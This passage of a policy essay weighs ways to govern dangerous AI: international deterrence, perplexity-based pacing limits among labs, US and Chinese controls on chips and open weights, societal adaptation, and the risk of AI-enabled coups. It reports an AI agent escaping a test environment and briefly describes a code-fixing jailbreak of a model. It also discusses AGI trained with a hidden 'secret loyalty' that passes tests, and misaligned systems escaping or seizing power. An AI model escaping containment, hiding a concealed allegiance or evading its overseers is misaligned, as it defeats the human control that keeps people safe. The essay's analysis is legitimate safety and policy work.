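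That last resort looks a lot like MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt as "toothless", because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Scher and colleagues agree that voluntary promises aren't enough, so they want inspectors with physical access to the chips. Both plans ultimately rely on force against a country that refuses to stop, and both assume the coalition can find whoever is breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that the spread of hardware makes it harder each year. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

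### Limits agreed among companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a much less demanding agreement, in which AI companies would set limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

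The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test document, the model assigns a probability *p* to the actual next token. The average of −ln *p* over the document is the model's loss, *L*, and its perplexity is *e^L*. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the company's scores and suggested limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

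Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. They say OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing work on its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

These gaps matter less if there are only a few participants who watch each other closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can stop together if each sees at once when the others stop. The proposal seems to rely on similar conditions, since it asks for a commitment from "every frontier lab". It isn't meant to create a cartel, though, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But each extra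 competitor would also have to agree, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He shares the aim of slowing down when necessary, and particularly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Perplexity measures only what a model has learned before that stage.

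A limit on perplexity could miss capabilities added after pre-training. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, so GLM-5.3 would have met any limit that GLM-5.2 met, even though it could build working exploits that earlier open-weight models could not. A small group that downloaded a model and refined it would have no pre-training score to report.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also gives an absurd example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on a text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks, and it may not always be clear what counts as a trick.

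Their more important objection is that companies would keep inventing better algorithms while the limit was in force. Thieves or departing staff could pass these on to developers who had never agreed to the limit. If algorithms improved threefold during a one-year pause and then leaked, an outsider could reach the limit with a third of the compute. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a temporary slowdown would provide time, but they would much prefer one that also limited progress in pre-training algorithms, which would be a version of MIRI's research restrictions.

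A pause at the frontier would have one clear advantage in a wide-access world. Small actors depend on copying, and for a while there would be nothing better to copy. But if open-weight developers outside the agreement kept their current pace, they would reach the limit within months. Almost everyone would then have AI at that limit, so it would protect people from misuse only if the companies had set it below the level at which a small group could do great harm.

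### Are small actors a common enemy?

The opposite argument is that the spread of AI could make agreements between governments easier. The United States and China each fear what the other might do with AGI, but neither wants terrorists to have it. Two American and two Chinese contributors debate this in a collection of essays from a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

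In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues for cooperation between the two countries. He thinks they could do a lot by themselves because they dominate AI. He proposes common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't simply switch to the country with the weaker rules. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up hotlines for emergencies, such as a group attacking one country and making the attack seem to come from the other.

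The other three broadly agree with him that the danger is real but disagree about what would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's measures but doubts they will work while the great powers are preparing to use the same technologies against each other. Laboratories and computers also lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier to verify. He ends by proposing, as a deliberate provocation, that China and Taiwan find a form of coexistence both can accept. In his view, rivals still need to settle their dispute even when they face a common enemy.

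Qi Haotian is more hopeful about small, practical steps, such as parallel safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions. But he opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back poorer countries and widen the technology gap. He would rather strengthen regulators and technical safeguards. He also questions the line between states and everyone else, because models, data and skilled people move constantly between governments, companies and individual developers.

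Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from enough. The nuclear nonproliferation system kept bombs from terrorists partly by controlling materials, and he argues that governments can't simply repeat this with a technology that is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use everywhere. He wants the two governments to start a wider effort through the United Nations. Like Qi, he rejects a general denial of technology, but he puts more emphasis on keeping the most dangerous abilities, and the inputs they require, away from small actors.

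Chan's argument is strongest for measures that demand little of either government, but the more effective measures would burden one country more than the other. Stopping the release of dangerous open-weight models would affect Chinese companies most, since they publish many of the best open-weight models, and Beijing could reasonably see tighter chip controls as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Sharing details of an attempted attack might also reveal weaknesses that the other government could exploit. And governments may not always oppose the crimes they are supposed to prevent together. The FBI, for example, accused North Korea of the Binance theft of October 2026.

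### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The record of talks modestly supports the argument. According to Zheng, the first official dialogue on AI between the US and China, in Geneva in May 2024, had no substantive result. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement he calls largely symbolic.

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

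Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

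The governments have publicly adopted something like the hotline, one of Chan's three proposals. The November understanding covers what their own armed forces do, and nothing announced so far would make it harder for a gang to obtain a dangerous model. So fear of small actors has not yet produced much cooperation, though it may if one of them carries out a major attack.

The incident channel could still be very useful in a wide-access world. If hackers disabled a large American data centre and left traces pointing to China, Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and share what it knew about the real attackers. Washington would then have to decide, probably within hours, whether to believe Beijing.

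## Could governments limit access, or would societies have to adapt?

Governments can limit who builds the most advanced AI, because that takes huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. They have much less control over who gets an older system that is good enough for a particular attack, and that control shrinks every year as such systems get cheaper. Restrictions could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months or perhaps years. The benefit of that delay depends on whether societies use the time to prepare.

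### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states with measures based on the controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, and built-in safeguards would block harmful requests.

The controls on chips are the most detailed. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped worn-out chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

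Some of the enforcement could be automatic. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could then shut the chip down if it left the permitted area or missed a regular authorisation. Firmware could also stop chips from connecting to any not on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster.

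Supporters of compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI, concentrate on chips because they are easier to control than other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and weights, which can be copied anywhere once published. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws over 25 megawatts, as much as roughly 20,000 American homes, and fills a building that is visible by satellite. Its owner can refuse to sell or rent the chips to a particular customer. Inspectors can count the chips and calculate what they can do, and a handful of companies dominate the main stages of making them. Controls on chips would also not affect most people, since AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

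These advantages mostly disappear at a small scale. A machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. Some specialised models also take little computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to allow for this by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Lower thresholds cover more of the dangerous models, but also more harmless research.

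### Controlling the frontier or a fixed ability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe. But she thinks a permanent effort to keep such AI from terrorists would fail and take away a lot of freedom.

Her argument depends on whether a policy tries to control the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a beginner hack a power grid. The most capable AI gets more expensive to build each year, so few developers can build it and governments can watch them. A fixed capability gets cheaper to build after it first appears. Terrorists don't need the most capable AI, so a policy against misuse has to control fixed capabilities.

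Toner imagines that engineers keep finding ways to make a nuclear bomb with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, governments could track large quantities of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

As a rough illustration, suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and the amount needed falls threefold each year. Soil contains about three grams of uranium per tonne, of which less than 1% is uranium-235. The top metre of a 1,000-square-metre garden would therefore hold about 30 grams of uranium-235, enough for a bomb after about six years.

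The cost of training an AI to a given standard has fallen rapidly, and nothing similar has happened with nuclear weapons. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class cluster will run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. Controls on chips can encourage this trend. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have responded to a shortage of computing power by making their models more efficient.

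A policy to restrict a fixed level of AI capability therefore has to cover more people each year. Inspectors might start with a few dozen data centres, then move on to universities and small companies, and eventually to anyone who owns a gaming computer. At each stage they would disturb more innocent people and be more likely to miss someone who meant harm.

Some people reply that the frontier still matters most, because defenders could use the best model to stop attackers with a worse one. Toner thinks this would work in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort, since a better model can't protect a power company that hasn't started using it.

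### The American controls of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department had required an export licence to supply the models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

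The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration of the jailbreak found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its view, the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told it.

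The government had removed the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

While the order lasted, nobody outside Anthropic could use the two American models, but anyone in the world could still download open-weight models. The best of these trailed the frontier by months. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the general point that blocking one provider may not control an ability and may only determine who has to look for it elsewhere.

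Other governments noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, or depending less on foreign technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

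But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost access.

Under a second control, which took effect on 19 November, the United States requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

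The rule would only delay a gang with a few graphics cards from getting the next open-weight model until another developer, in China or elsewhere, released one as good.

### Can governments restrict open weights?

Stopping the release of weights would affect small actors much more, but the United States has mostly avoided trying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 US rule that controlled exports of advanced chips and some closed models' weights but exempted any model with public weights. In 2026 some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models to retaliate for the alleged distillation of American models. Technology companies campaigned against restrictions. One of their letters, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open-weight models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet.

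Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open-weight models should still have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would be less drastic than a ban but also less effective against misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

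The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The government was using narrower measures, such as limits on its own purchases, while American companies tried to make their closed models harder to distil. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that can help them extract the model's reasoning.

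A ban might also conflict with the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system protect free speech in case they do. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse. One country's ban also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

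China has more influence over the supply, because its companies publish many of the best open-weight models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), its commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July 2026 to discuss options for limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One official reason, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), was that people could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure.

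The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, and would exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called it a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so now. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had expected a tiered system in which companies would release basic models freely and submit frontier models to a security review, while the most sensitive models would stay in China.

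The American directive blocked access to models on servers where Anthropic could watch for misuse and close accounts. China's draft would leave that kind of access alone and control the transfer of the technology itself, which is better suited to keeping dangerous AI from small groups. It is unclear how strict the draft would be in practice, since the ministry has also promised simpler licences for open-source exports. Reviewers could also make mistakes. CNAS points out that there are no reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that an open-weight model that wrongly passed a review would spread worldwide.

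### What would stop a group with a few chips?

The value of each measure depends on whether the group already has a model that is good enough for its purpose:

| Measure | Effect on a large developer | Effect on a group with a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and inspections for chips | Can slow it down or limit its size | Very little, because the group needs so few |
| Location and networking locks | Make smuggling and secret clusters harder | None on existing gaming cards |
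| The November rule on data centres | Slows Chinese developers | Indirect: the next open-weight model may come later |
| Safeguards and customer checks on closed models | Limit what its customers can do | Useful until a good enough model is free to download |
| Security for weights | Protects against theft | Strong until the first leak |
| Keeping dangerous weights private | Costs it users and influence | Strong if every capable developer does it |

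Keeping dangerous weights private and secure would do the most to stop such a group, but a single release or theft could undo it. After that, the other measures could delay a better model but would do almost nothing about the one already in circulation.

Measures aimed at small groups also fail to address some of the danger from governments. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army. Restricting public releases would not prevent that.

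### Watching everyone

If dangerous AI were cheap and already in circulation, a government determined to prevent every attack would have to monitor people rather than chips. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and flags suspicious ones to an officer at a monitoring station, who reviews them and decides whether to send help or the police.

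Bostrom does not recommend building this system today. He argues that if someone invented a weapon that almost anyone could use to destroy a city or worse, which he calls a type-1 black ball, civilisation might not survive without roughly this level of policing. Every country would have to take part, because an attacker would need only one unmonitored place.

The loss of privacy would be enormous, and almost everyone affected would be innocent. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If the AI wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000 each day, the monitoring stations would receive 80,000 false alarms a day. People might also stop doing lawful things that could look suspicious, including research on defences. Whoever ran the system could use it to stay in power, a danger discussed in the next section.

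The tags would be least useful against hacking, the kind of attack where AI already needs the least human help. Someone who asks a copied AGI to break into a power company does nothing that looks unusual on camera. To catch that person, governments would also have to monitor what every computer was doing.

Toner notes that some people in AI safety have proposed totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. She urges supporters of nonproliferation who don't want such surveillance to avoid implying that they do. She finds that many of them want only a delay of a year or two.

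### Using a delay to prepare

Toner's alternative starts from what she calls an adaptation buffer, the gap between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability, or by forecasting the ability before it appears so that preparations start earlier. She therefore supports limited nonproliferation, including the current practice of keeping the newest frontier models closed for a time.

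*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts measures for adapting to AI into three kinds. Some avoid a harmful use of AI, for instance by making it harder or riskier to attempt. Some defend against it, so that an attempt does no harm. Others remedy the harm afterwards. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, one that becomes more important as the number of developers grows.

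The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that resilience should be the priority because it works wherever a threat comes from. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about what serious nonproliferation would require. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so governments would have to license releases and perhaps restrict even online access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. The nuclear regime was enormously expensive, but governments didn't have to rebuild it every few years. AI will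 probably not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and each new one could become a reason for more controls.

Their essay gives two American precedents. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

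Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The June directive did all three. Such measures can still be right, as the essay acknowledges, but they need a stronger justification. When the harm could be catastrophic, waiting for proof of it could be a terrible mistake. The precedents of bomb recipes and encryption are also less reassuring than they look, because neither could have killed millions of people.

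### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Much of the disagreement concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues say that technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, while those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. They put AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group.

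In biology, a virus copies itself, but a vaccine or cure takes a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. For infrastructure, the problem is patch lag. Power and water companies may leave a known security hole open for years because they can't interrupt service, the software's maker has closed, or newer software won't work with their equipment. Browsers such as Chrome are in a much better position because they receive frequent updates.

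Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about software. For years, automated tools have found security holes on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. The change was painful at first. Kapoor and Narayanan recall when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. But governments did not have to restrict the tools for this change to happen.

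These positions are partly compatible, because the balance varies by target. A company with skilled programmers and automatic updates may well gain more from AI than its attackers do, but a small water company may not. Past experience may also make the present change look easier than it is, because the older tools found possible holes and left people to exploit them, while GLM-5.3 can build the whole attack.

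### A worked example: software

When AI hacking spread in 2026, defenders had a buffer of about five months. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of security holes in Firefox and some decades-old flaws in other widely used programs. By September, people could download GLM-5.3, which also builds working exploits.

To protect water companies in that time, a government would first have to warn them what was coming. Software suppliers with early access to the closed model could search their products for security flaws and release patches. The water companies would then have to install the patches, disconnect machines that nobody could update, and practise running their pumps by hand. Toner suggests similar measures, including large-scale training for infrastructure providers and plans for recovering from a major attack.

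Installing the repairs would probably take the longest. Suppose that half of the remaining unprotected systems receive a given repair every *h* months. After a buffer of *B* months, the share that is still exposed is

*2^(−B/h)*

| Time for half of systems to receive the repair | Still exposed after 6 months | Still exposed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
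| 12 months | 71% | 50% |
| 3 years | 89% | 79% |

In this model, halving the time it takes to install repairs helps exactly as much as doubling the buffer. Faster repairs also protect people against every hole that anyone finds later, while a longer buffer helps only once, with one new ability. For the slowest systems, an extra six months of buffer makes little difference unless repairs also get faster.

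The Firefox experiment shows that early preparation isn't enough. Months after Mythos had found hundreds of security holes, GLM-5.3 could still break into each new version of the browser by exploiting the patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a repair and users receiving it. To close that gap, Mozilla would have to deliver repairs sooner or publish them later.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments and companies to pay for this kind of work beyond the technology industry. Schools, hospitals, small businesses and local governments would get AI-assisted tests of their defences, and researchers would earn rewards for reporting security flaws in the systems these organisations use. This would cost money every year, though a successful attack on a hospital is also expensive.

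### A worked example: an epidemic

Preparing for a biological attack would take longer. Suppose tests in January show that a new closed model substantially helps beginners make a known virus. Suppose also that an open-weight model will probably match it by July.

Governments could make an attack harder by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check both their customers and the sequences they request. This could start within months, because some companies already do it. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Checks against a list of known viruses could also miss a new one. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest paying trusted experts to look for such gaps before an attacker does.

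Governments could also have protective equipment ready by July. A country with ten million essential workers would need 1.8 billion disposable masks to give each worker a new one every day for six months. Factories that made ten million extra masks a day could produce that many in six months, just in time. The country would need far fewer masks if they were reusable. Either kind would help against any virus that spreads through the air, including one nobody had identified yet.

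Medicines are the hardest part of adapting. Toner recommends work on broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly increase production. None would be ready in six months unless work had started years earlier. She thought the buffer for known viruses had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers her lists as examples of the scale of effort needed.

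Most of these measures would also help in a natural epidemic, so they are easier to justify than restrictions whose only benefit is preventing an attack that may never happen.

### When adaptation is too slow

Governments have known about many of these measures for years and have not paid for enough of them. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way government works, particularly in the United States. Resilience needs new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, but they give no particular reason to expect this soon. If governments don't improve, the preparations may never happen, and a restriction that works for a while may be the only practical option.

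Faster AI progress could also leave even a competent government too little time to adapt. If AI research went three times as fast and open-weight models stayed as close to the leading models in ability, a six-month buffer would shrink to two months. Hospitals would still need as long to replace their equipment, and medical trials would still take time. In the formula above, if it takes six months to repair half the holes in a group of systems, 79% would remain at the end of a two-month buffer, compared with 50% after six months.

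Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She says she would not much like humanity's chances in that case. An improvement in post-training could also make models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving society no time to adapt. Z.ai has already done something close to this by building GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor.

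These risks strengthen the case for delaying releases, and the two sides partly agree on that. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. *Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing open-weight models in tiers and investing in preparedness. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should try to block a dangerous ability permanently, and how much freedom to give up in the attempt.

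Adaptation is weakest against loss of control. People have long experience of dealing with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, as Toner points out, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do include a loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. People might have time to notice and reverse a gradual loss of control, but they might not have time if an AGI escaped and hid.

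Toner is more favourable to controls on chips when the danger is an AGI that nobody can control. Such a system will probably appear first at the frontier, where developers need huge clusters that governments can find. She thinks firmware locks could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, though the locks would need much more technical work. Such controls could delay the first uncontrollable system. But if its weights then leaked, a few chips might be enough to run another copy.

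## Would the world be safer if only governments could build AGI?

If only governments could build AGI, there would probably be fewer attacks by small groups and fewer careless builders. But governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, and AGI could free a leader from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The world would be safer overall only if something still held those governments in check. Governments might also lose their monopoly, because software is much easier to steal than plutonium.

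### The case for state control

A few governments can bargain with each other in a way that thousands of small actors cannot. In a crisis, the leaders of the nuclear powers can telephone each other. The threat of retaliation can also deter governments, because others know where to find them, but it cannot deter a gang nobody can find in the same way.

Governments also have long experience guarding dangerous secrets. They vet their staff, keep sensitive computers off the internet and imprison people who leak. A company can copy some of these methods, but it has to hire quickly and sell its product to the public.

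Democratic governments answer to voters, courts and legislatures, while a company's directors answer mainly to shareholders. Other governments lack this accountability, and secrecy weakens it even in democracies. The American public learned of the Manhattan Project after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

The best evidence for state control is that no terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon since 1945. Governments deserve some of the credit, but their success in guarding a rare material doesn't show that they could guard a file that is easy to copy.

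Governments have also used the bomb themselves. Estimates of the death toll in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

### How AGI could make a coup easier

Even dictators need many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers have to obey orders to shoot, officials have to carry out policies, and workers have to keep the economy running. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the plot collapsed within three days.

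Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection through three mechanisms. They work at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

The most direct way for a leader to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that obey whoever is in charge. A government might start for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army. Drones and robots replace soldiers, and AI systems replace intelligence analysts, prosecutors and tax inspectors. If the designers make these systems obey the head of government, each step removes some of the people who could have refused an illegal order. Eventually the leader can ignore a court or cancel an election without help from anyone who objects.

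This could begin well short of a coup. The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by a researcher with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, imagines a data centre full of AI tax inspectors. If a government told them to go after its political opponents, none of them would resign or talk to a journalist.

Another mechanism is secret loyalty, in which somebody involved in building an AGI trains it to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. It passes its tests because it behaves normally until that person needs it. If the AGI then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and armies and ministries may adopt the new systems without knowing about it. The plotter doesn't have to hold public office, and could be a company's chief executive or a senior engineer. The plotter also wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded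 with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

The third mechanism is exclusive access to the best AGI. A small group of officials planning a coup could run thousands of copies as strategists, hackers, propagandists and weapons designers, instead of recruiting experts who might report them. They could then plan in more detail than a general staff, while their opponents might have only a weaker public model to help them respond.

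All three are easier if only governments can build AGI. The government that builds the AGI also commands the army that uses it, so a head of state has less need to win over an outside company. There are fewer independent experts who could discover a secret loyalty. And the policy is meant to give governments exclusive access.

Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, so the case rests on reasoning about what AGI could do. It holds only if AI can replace people in jobs that involve physical force, which requires robots and drones as well as intelligence, and if the systems reliably do what the plotters want. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves.

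Developers could train AGI to refuse to help with a coup, much as they train today's models to refuse other requests. The July essay argues that this probably wouldn't be enough. An AI in a secret military facility has only the information its users give it, so it may not detect that its task is part of a plot. Armies will also want systems that follow orders predictably. The essay also opposes letting AI leak state secrets when it disapproves of a policy, even though people sometimes do so for good reasons.

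The essay's alternative is to use AI to watch the government. An AI auditor could read far more documents than a human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show it more secrets. Legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens would need strong models of their own. According to the essay, legislatures and courts are now adopting AI much more slowly than presidents and ministries.

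A world where only governments can build AGI could include such auditors, if governments allowed them. But a leader planning a coup would have a strong incentive to delay or weaken them, and people without their own AGI would find it hard to object.

### What governments have done with their power

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the term democide for murder by governments, which excludes soldiers killed in battle. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) put the total for 1900 to 1987 at 169 million people. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, mainly by adding 50 million deaths under colonial rule and 38 million in China's famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had come to regard as intentional.

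These totals are very uncertain. Whether a famine counts as murder depends on what the leaders knew and intended, and Rummel had to combine incompatible estimates of varying quality. He estimated 62 million deaths for the Soviet Union. After the Soviet archives opened, the historian Timothy Snyder estimated that about six million civilians were deliberately killed under Stalin, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. The two estimates cover different periods, but that explains little of the difference.

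Terrorists have killed far fewer people than governments have. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records a little over 400,000 deaths between 1970 and 2017, or roughly 9,000 a year. Rummel's original total averages about 1.9 million a year. Even if that total were ten times too high, governments would have killed over 20 times as many people each year as terrorists did. This is only a rough comparison, because the periods differ and governments have killed fewer people in recent decades.

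Private individuals aren't harmless either. Ordinary murderers kill around 450,000 people a year worldwide, but nearly always one or a few at a time.

Governments had armies, prisons and control of the food supply, and terrorists didn't, so the comparison doesn't show that officials are more murderous than other people. A small group with AGI might have some of the same power, which makes the low death toll from terrorism weak evidence about a world where many people can build AGI. The record of governments is more relevant to a world where only they can build it, because it shows what some of them did when nobody could stop them.

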